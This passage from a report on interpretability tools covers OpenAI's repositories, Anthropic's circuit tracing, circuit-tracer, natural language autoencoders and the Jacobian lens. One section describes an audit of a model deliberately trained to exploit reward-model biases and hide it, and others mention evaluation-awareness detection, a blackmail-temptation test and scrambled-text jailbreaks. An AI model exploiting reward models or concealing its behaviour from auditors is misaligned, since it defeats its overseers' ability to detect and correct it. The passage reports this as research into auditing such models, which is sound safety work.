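OpenAI made few changes to its earlier repositories once they were public. Ecosyste.ms gives these dates:

| Repository | Published | Last recorded change | Open issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations | May 2023 | 6 March 2024 | 15 in September 2024 |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | 4 June 2024 | 9 in April 2025 |
| TopK autoencoders | June 2024 | 19 July 2024 | 6 in March 2025 |

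SourcePulse's *sparse_autoencoder by openai*, an automated tracker's page on the third repository, later listed the last change as a year old and the maintainers as inactive. The tracker isn't very reliable, since it missed the repository's licence, but its entry is consistent with the dates above.

These dates alone don't show neglect. Supporting code is meant to let readers check a paper, and it can do that unchanged for years as long as it runs and the data remain available. Frequent changes could make the original results harder to reproduce. A maintained tool, by contrast, needs someone to answer users' questions, fix faults, add new models and adapt the code when the software it depends on changes.

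The autoencoder repository is supporting code. Its first version lacked the training program, which Leo Gao added after a user asked when it would appear. Ecosyste.ms lists four proposed code changes to the repository in total. Two were accepted, and both were probably the authors' own. For TransformerLens, it lists 102 proposals from 36 people in a year, 73 of them accepted.

The Transformer Debugger is a harder case, because OpenAI presented it as a tool for investigating models and included instructions for changing the code. It also needs a server, a web application and files from OpenAI's online storage to work together, so more can go wrong. In late 2024, the debugger's open issues listed by Ecosyste.ms included a failure to download model files and an application that couldn't connect to its server.

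Staff departures may have contributed. The debugger and the autoencoders both came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that two of the autoencoder paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI in the month before the announcement. By December, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, called the interpretability team "departed but not forgotten". This was an exaggeration, because Gao and the debugger's lead, Dan Mossing, later published the sparse models at OpenAI. They had moved on to another paper, much as Lerner and Tirole's account would predict.

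People outside OpenAI have taken over some of the code's upkeep. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia adapted the 2023 explanation code to newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. He also made a copy of the autoencoder code, *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*, to remove its requirements for particular versions of other software.

OpenAI's autoencoder repository will need more repairs. Its example loads GPT-2 through HookedTransformer, so it will stop working with new versions of TransformerLens once the library's maintainers remove that component.

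## Circuit tracing: Anthropic's method and its open version

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a language model produced a particular token. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two papers about its own models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku. As OpenAI did with its GPT-4 autoencoder, Anthropic published the method but did not release the trained components. Two months later, it released circuit-tracer, a free library that draws the same kind of graph for open-weight models.

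### Making influence linear

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by replacing a model's multi-layer perceptrons with the latents of a cross-layer transcoder. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on each token. The swap is far from perfect. They also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model, and the best of these gave the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.)

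To study a single prompt, they make the altered model match the real one exactly. At each layer, they add the difference between the perceptron's real output and the transcoder's imitation of it. They also record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the real run and hold them fixed. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws from every earlier token, and the normalisation factors rescale the residual stream before each component.

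Both of these normally depend on the activations, so doubling one latent could have almost any effect further on. Once they are fixed, doubling a latent doubles its direct contribution to every later latent. Each arrow in the graph is then a simple product:

influence of s on t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of all direct routes from latent s to latent t, which can pass through the residual stream or attention heads but not through other latents. The influences on a latent add up to the value compared with its threshold.

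The altered model gives the same output as the original on this prompt only because the researchers added the errors back. The match is therefore not evidence that the original model computes its answer the way the graph shows, which has to be tested separately.

### From Dallas to Austin

To complete the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a model might recall a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The following example uses invented numbers and a much smaller graph than a real one.

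1. A "Dallas" latent has strength 5 and a weight of 0.8 to a "Texas" latent, so it contributes 4. A "state" latent contributes 1.5, and the transcoder's error contributes 0.5. The total is 6, which is above the threshold, so the "Texas" latent has strength 6.
2. The "Texas" latent has a weight of 0.5 to the output "Austin" and contributes 3. The "Dallas" latent also contributes 1 directly.
3. The program converts these contributions to shares. "Texas" supplies 3/4 of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 1/4. "Dallas" also supplies 4/6 of the input to "Texas", so its total influence on the answer is 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/6 = 0.75. The total is also 0.75 for "Texas", about 0.19 for "state" and 0.06 for the error.
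4. The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80 per cent of the sum of these totals. "Dallas" and "Texas" have 1.5 out of 1.75, or 86 per cent, so it drops the other two.

In a full graph, a latent can affect the answer through paths of many lengths. If A is the table of direct shares, the total influence is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The default pruning settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group similar latents by hand into "supernodes", such as one for latents related to Texas.

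Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the open library, and found a group of Texas latents between Dallas and Austin. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1 per cent. They then multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set a group of California latents, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original strength. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3 per cent, and "Austin" fell to 8.7 per cent.

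Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia tested the two steps separately. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that suppressing the "capital" group changed the model's output to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. The second result is especially informative because the output was still a state capital, but of the wrong state.

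These tests are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate Texas step, but weaker evidence of how much it relies on that step, because the interventions are so strong. For instance, a transcoder latent is never negative in normal use, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The graph for this prompt also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin that bypass the Texas step.

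### How well the predictions hold up

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that computes the final digit and others that estimate the sum. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The final-digit path seems to be separate from the others, but the graph didn't predict the exact answer.

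In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured the change in later ones. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The researchers also made the same changes in the real model and in the altered model that the graph describes. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

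Two of their choices made it easier for the tests to succeed. They usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range that had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during interventions, so the tests couldn't reveal mistakes caused by ignoring changes in attention.

### What the graph leaves out

Since the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model picked out that word. In much simpler models, this happens because certain attention heads attend to what followed "Aunt" last time. Older methods could explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues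 call the case something of a regression.

Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

Transcoder errors cause a different kind of gap, because they appear in the graph as nodes that influence others but are themselves unexplained. One measure of their effect is the replacement score, the share of influence that can be traced to the words of the prompt rather than to errors. In the Dallas example it would be 94 per cent. In one of Anthropic's published graphs of the 18-layer model, it was 61 per cent with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with separate transcoders for each layer.

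Errors are worst on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because attempts to get past a model's safeguards often use similarly altered text.

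Graphs also show only active latents, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that it suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why it made up a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why those latents were inactive. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin" reveals them, but the researcher has to think of the comparison first.

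Some of these gaps may close. Anthropic later extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia lists a version from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in China that also covers attention.

### What Anthropic published in March 2025

Anthropic's March release included advice on training cross-layer transcoders, details of the pruning procedure and the code for its interactive graph viewer. It did not include the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameters are also secret. Anyone can browse the paper's Haiku graphs on Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). But outsiders can't generate graphs for their own prompts or repeat the interventions, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the findings about Haiku.

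Outside researchers could apply the method to other models if they trained the transcoders themselves. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, or roughly nine days. Training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours, or 160 days. Many university groups can afford the smaller run, but the larger one is much harder without a cluster.

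Circuit tracing may be possible without transcoders. In Anthropic's tests, graphs built from the model's own neurons were clearly worse, although Ameisen and colleagues expected them to be useful too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons and got similar results, but acknowledged that single neurons tend to be harder to interpret than latents. If this works for many behaviours, outsiders will need only an open-weight model and software, and will not depend on whoever can afford to train transcoders.

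### The library of May 2025

When the project began, nobody had published code for Anthropic's method of finding circuits. Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote an open version as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme. According to Anthropic, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, two lead authors on the March paper, mentored them, and Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges led Decode Research's work on the web version.

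The Fellows first used TransformerLens as their access library. The main object in circuit-tracer combines a model with its transcoders and is built on TransformerLens's HookedTransformer class, so researchers can also use it for ordinary TransformerLens experiments. The first transcoders for Gemma 2 2B came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and the Fellows trained their own for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They later added cross-layer transcoders for both models and single-layer transcoders for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters.

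The library builds a graph by tracing back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95 per cent of the probability. It then prunes the graph, opens it in Anthropic's viewer and lets the researcher change any latent. It doesn't train transcoders, because other free libraries already did that.

Much of the engineering went into saving memory. A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it is used to explain, so circuit-tracer loads the decoders from disk only when it uses them. Gemma 2 2B then fits on the free graphics processors in Google's Colab notebooks. Earlier open software for finding circuits of latents had handled models of up to 2 billion parameters, and circuit-tracer handled models of up to 14 billion. The whole model still had to fit on one graphics processor.

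The library paper reports two experiments: the Dallas test and one in which Gemma 2 2B completes "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. The graph for the second has separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish, and when Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish latents to −2 times their strength, the model continued in English. Both experiments repeat findings from Anthropic's work on Haiku. They show that the method works on a small open model, but two chosen prompts can't show how often its graphs are right.

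### Version 0.3.1 and the nnsight engine

By January 2026, circuit-tracer could also run on nnsight. Chanin and colleagues credited version 0.3.1 to Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman of NDIF and David Chanin, who develops Decode's SAELens library. That version let Neuronpedia draw graphs for Gemma 3. It also made circuit-tracer usable with any language model in Hugging Face's standard format, once someone writes a short description of the model's parts and supplies transcoders. Some of this work is older, since the November 2025 library paper already describes an nnsight engine.

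*circuit-tracer* still uses TransformerLens by default. Its PyPI page describes the alternative engine, nnsight, as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient, though Gemma 3 requires it. The default engine relies on HookedTransformer, which TransformerLens plans to drop, so circuit-tracer's maintainers have a reason to finish the move to nnsight.

### The joint review of August 2025

About ten weeks after the release, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research jointly published what they had found with the method. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the software: circuit-tracer, EleutherAI's Attribute library, and code that Goodfire wrote for its own use.

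The groups reproduced many of the original findings, including the Texas step. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. Because the models were small, their behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's. The groups also confirmed, on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, that cross-layer transcoders give better graphs than single-layer ones, even at roughly equal parameter counts. The gap was not dramatic, so single-layer transcoders are still a reasonable option for groups that lack the compute for cross-layer ones.

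Several attempted improvements failed. Skip transcoders, which handle part of a perceptron's work with a linear term, reconstructed GPT-2's activations better but did not give better graphs. The reviewers suspected that the linear term passed on errors from earlier layers. Skip transcoders had a small advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. Four months later, Google DeepMind nevertheless recommended the skip versions in Gemma Scope 2 because they did better at a given sparsity. The review's results suggest that anyone who wants attribution graphs should test that recommendation on the graphs themselves.

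The teams also trained the transcoders further so that GPT-2 with all its perceptrons replaced would predict text more like the original. This cut the measured difference between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But it did not make the model's internal steps easier to trace. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the teams dropped the idea.

The August tests contradict the March paper on the importance of shuffling training data. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders were significantly worse without shuffling, which mixes activations from many texts in each batch. In the August tests, leaving it out made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. This matters to small groups because full shuffling requires storing the activations first, and those for a billion tokens from Llama's 1-billion-parameter model take up more than 130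 terabytes. The review suggests that large batches may make shuffling less important, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

A more fundamental dispute concerns how models add numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs instead show separate latents for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The March paper treated the two accounts as complementary. Lindsey and colleagues were more critical of their own method and wrote that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometry. A graph may therefore describe each sum correctly but miss the general rule that connects them.

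Goodfire's experiment raises a similar doubt. GPT-2 had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna had already explained in 2023, using other methods, how GPT-2 does this. The transcoder latents formed a collection of rough rules, some active only for starting years close to 11. One latent promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the result as a successful replication but notes that the transcoder may break the computation down differently from earlier methods. Neither the experiment nor the review shows which description is closer to what GPT-2 does.

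The review is not an independent audit, because its first two authors helped invent the method and Lin writes that Anthropic had spent considerable time helping the other groups implement it. That makes the negative results more believable, since the authors had little reason to exaggerate them. But the successes came with expert help, and a group working only from the published paper might have had more trouble.

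### Whose tool it is

Several organisations supplied the parts of the first version:

| Part | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Method and graph viewer | Anthropic |
| Library code | Hanna and Piotrowski, as Anthropic Fellows |
| Access library | TransformerLens |
| Models | Google (Gemma 2 2B), Meta (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Transcoders | Google DeepMind for Gemma, the Fellows for Llama |
| Web version | Decode Research |

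Anthropic has a good claim to the credit. Its researchers developed the method, its programme supported the two main programmers, and two of its staff mentored them and co-authored the library paper. Chanin and colleagues, who have worked on the software, call it Anthropic's library. Anthropic's part was also the hardest to replace. EleutherAI and Goodfire both wrote their own code, so some open version would probably have appeared without the Fellows, but they and the Fellows were all following Anthropic's paper.

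The method itself supports the case for joint work. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs use essentially the same core logic as the work of Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, who included Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens. The Fellows also used Gemma Scope's transcoders for their main model instead of training their own, though they could probably have trained them, as they did for Llama.

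The later history is stronger evidence for joint work. Two of the three people credited with version 0.3.1 came from NDIF and Decode Research, and the third, Hanna, listed the University of Amsterdam as his affiliation in the library paper. That paper links to a repository under the safety-research account, while the citation on PyPI links to one under Decode Research. It is therefore reasonable to call the original release Anthropic's and the library people now use a joint project.

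Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on the Neuronpedia website by 13 June 2025, two weeks after the release, and just over 7,000 by early August. Lerner and Tirole predict this kind of early burst of attention for a company's release. They also predict few updates afterwards, but updates to the library continued, in part because Decode and NDIF had their own uses for it.

Having so many contributors makes it less clear who is responsible for the software. An account called Caerii uploaded version 0.5.0 to PyPI from its own copy of the code, and the installation instructions there point to that copy rather than Decode Research's repository.

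## Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens: Anthropic's 2026 releases

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in ordinary prose and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The Jacobian lens is a formula that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Anthropic published the NLA in May 2026 and the lens in July. Both produce words that researchers can read directly, whereas with a sparse autoencoder researchers must work out what each latent means. As with circuit tracing, Anthropic tested the methods mainly on Claude and released working versions for other companies' open-weight models.

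### From an activation to prose and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which an activation from the original model replaces a placeholder token, and it writes a few short paragraphs about that activation. The other, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

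If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of:

loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. For example, if outputting the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

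The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original activation and adjusting its parameters to reduce the difference. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses whole words, and no small adjustment turns one word into a slightly better one. Instead, it learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction. For the activation at "Lisbon", a description that mentions a Portuguese city might give a loss of 0.1 and one that mentions bad weather a loss of 0.4, so the verbalizer would learn to mention Portuguese cities more often.

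This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. For these summaries, they asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be tracking as it read each text, so the finished descriptions may partly reflect Opus's ideas about language models.

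They also tested whether the two models were passing information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Invented details and useful themes

NLAs often produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one produced the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so training for longer may not reduce it.

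Anyone can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning, which NLAs are built to provide, are much harder to check. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe, which only multiplies and adds, is much less able to do this.

The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations that they can test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. These examples are good evidence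 for the explanation because they don't depend on the NLA.

A second use is to detect when a model treats a situation as a test without stating this in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so the percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled and are more useful for comparing tests with each other. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the measure works. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA found fewer signs than appeared in the model's own answers.

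### An audit of a model with a planted flaw

The most demanding experiment was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had earlier trained to exploit reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

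Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could always question the model, and in different versions of the test it also had an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, a search tool for the training data, or a combination of these. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The cause was that the model was exploiting what it had learned about flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their judgement of 22 reports.

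Anthropic reported that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for their common cause, and it did not reliably help the agents.

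NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the pretraining text, because agents found the fictional paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

About six in seven audits with an NLA but no training data still failed, even though the set-up was favourable. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where an earlier study had already located the relevant information. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also began as a copy of the flawed model, which had already learned from the fictional documents, whereas the sparse autoencoder learned only from generic text.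 A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage, so the test is realistic for Anthropic, but it is less informative about outside auditors, who would need the model's parameters to build the NLA.

The researchers also changed the grading. They thought the rubric from an earlier study gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. That was reasonable, but it helps any tool that reads internals. Anthropic calls the experiment a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic hasn't released the parameters of Claude Haiku 3.5.

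### What came with the NLA paper

Anthropic released its training code, NLAs already trained for several open-weight models, and an interactive demo that it built with Neuronpedia. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the demo has two NLAs, which Anthropic trained for the chat versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each covers a single layer, layer 41 for Gemma and layer 53 for Llama, so a researcher interested in a different layer has to train another NLA.

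Neuronpedia also lets researchers run the two NLAs from their own programs. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, or 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough to study a few conversations closely, and users can request a higher limit. Lin and Chanin found that the verbalizer could sometimes label the latents of a sparse autoencoder too, but they did not know why and called for a proper study.

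Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method as an Anthropic Fellow, in the same programme that produced circuit-tracer. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something like it in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a closely related system at about the same time. An open version would therefore probably have appeared anyway, but perhaps not with a trained pair for a 70-billion-parameter model.

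### How the Jacobian lens reads a middle layer

A language model's last step is to multiply the final layer's activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. An older technique called the logit lens applies W_U to an earlier layer's activation, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but further back the result is often nonsense, because the skipped layers would have changed how the activation represents information.

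Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a second matrix, J, which estimates what the remaining layers do on average. Suppose that raising one number at layer 20 by 0.01 raises a certain number at the final layer by 0.03 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another. The ratios are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. J holds an average like this for every pairing of a number at layer 20 with a number at the final layer:

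J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers all these positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers then compute:

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function is the rescaling the model always applies before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over unrelated texts should keep the links between an activation and a word that hold in general, and remove those that depend on one prompt. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can detect a word that the model could write later, even if it is not about to write it.

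The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. It may also miss anything represented in a form that the model can't easily convert into words.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers.

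This could be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers changed it. Each word has a direction in the residual stream, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the new values would be 1 and 5. After the swap, the model answered 6.

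In the main test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 factual prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. They swapped the intermediate concept for a random one of the same type and counted a success if the answer matching the new concept became the model's first choice. The swap succeeded in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If the "ant" direction already contained some "6", so that the swap inserted the answer and skipped the reasoning, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

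The best evidence that the lens finds something the model relies on comes from a separate test with 90 prompts. The researchers found directions for the same kind of intermediate concept without using the lens, then split each direction into a part that lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

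The swaps worked less well when the same edit had to apply to many types of question. Replacing France with China correctly changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded on 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised this to 101.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words visible through the lens work like a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe makes information available to conscious thought. Part of the paper's argument is that the model needs these words for deliberate tasks but not for routine ones. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" among these words while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic says none of this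 shows whether Claude has experiences. The distinction between deliberate and routine tasks matters more to researchers using the lens as a tool, because it would show which behaviour the lens can explain.

### When the code appeared

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, dated 6 July 2026, announced a code repository and a Neuronpedia demo together with the paper. An early replication project, *JLence*, worked from a post about the method by someone named Nikolenko. Its note that there is "no public code for the post" seems to refer to Nikolenko's post rather than Anthropic's.

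Neuronpedia ran the lens from launch day, and its demo uses ready-made lenses from Anthropic's library. Anthropic therefore most likely released the code with the paper, and whoever wrote JLence either didn't know about it or preferred to start from scratch.

### What outsiders could reproduce

Anthropic sent a draft of the paper to Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a lens to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with just 25 short prompts. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he reports that the core claims held up. But on some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the argument from depth for that model. Nanda was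 still convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared form, though he was not convinced by every detail of the theory. He expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it to suggest explanations rather than confirm them.

The spider example also works on a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied the Jacobian lens to Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is one prompt with a known answer, so it is more an illustration of the method than a test.

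*JLence* is the most detailed of the replications and the least favourable. It ran on a Mac, using versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that five of six findings reproduced. One of the five is a check that the code computes the lens correctly, and another is a set of questions about the models' desires, which *JLence* describes as anecdotal. The other three are more substantial. The lens found the answer to a two-step question at earlier layers than the logit lens did, the models' layers fell into the expected zones, and a France-to-China swap changed several facts at once.

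The sixth finding, the split between deliberate and routine tasks, did not hold at any model size. Swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the passage's language, but it also made the model continue in French. On Gemma 2 9B, removing lens directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for the same number of random directions, so the lens directions did not seem especially important. The France-to-China swap also affected facts about other countries on that model, changing its answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing.

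JLence attributes the failure to model size, since Anthropic's results came from much larger models. That may be right, but JLence also used a simpler procedure than Anthropic's to remove the directions, which could explain the failure instead. Running Anthropic's own code on a large open-weight model would help distinguish between these explanations.

There is less outside evidence on NLAs. Andy Xu trained one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts. But Neuronpedia's staff couldn't reproduce the poetry result from Anthropic's paper, in which an NLA showed Claude Opus 4.6 choosing a rhyme before it began the line. The small NLA may be too weak to detect such planning, or the small Qwen model may not plan its rhymes.

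### Twenty minutes on a Mac, or 576 processor-hours

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage of NLA training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 16 × 36 = 576 processor-hours, not counting the first stage of training on summaries. Anthropic had estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model, would take 210 hours on one H100.

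Running NLAs also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, including many of the ones they audit.

The lens takes little compute. Nanda estimates that ten prompts of 128 tokens are enough to compute it. Each prompt requires one backward pass through the model for every number in the final activation. For Gemma 2 9B, that is 3,584 passes per prompt, or 35,840 for ten prompts. *JLence* computed the matrices for that model in about 20 minutes on a Mac, using only a small sample of text, and those for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in about 90 seconds. Reading an activation afterwards takes little more than two matrix multiplications.

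A student with a good computer can therefore make a lens for a small model on the day the model is released. Making an NLA for a large model takes a cluster, or someone willing to pay for one. Within days of the lens's release, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, while its May and July posts name only three NLAs, two from Anthropic and one from Xu. Cost is probably not the only reason for this gap, since the lens also has fewer settings to get wrong.

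The trade-off is that the lens expresses less than an NLA. An NLA can produce a sentence saying that the model seems to regard a user as a Russian speaker, whereas the lens can produce only "Russian", which the reader has to interpret. Nanda reports that, in Anthropic's tests, auditing agents using the lens did about as well as those using NLAs on some tasks but much worse at explaining the language switching.

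### Tools for other companies' models

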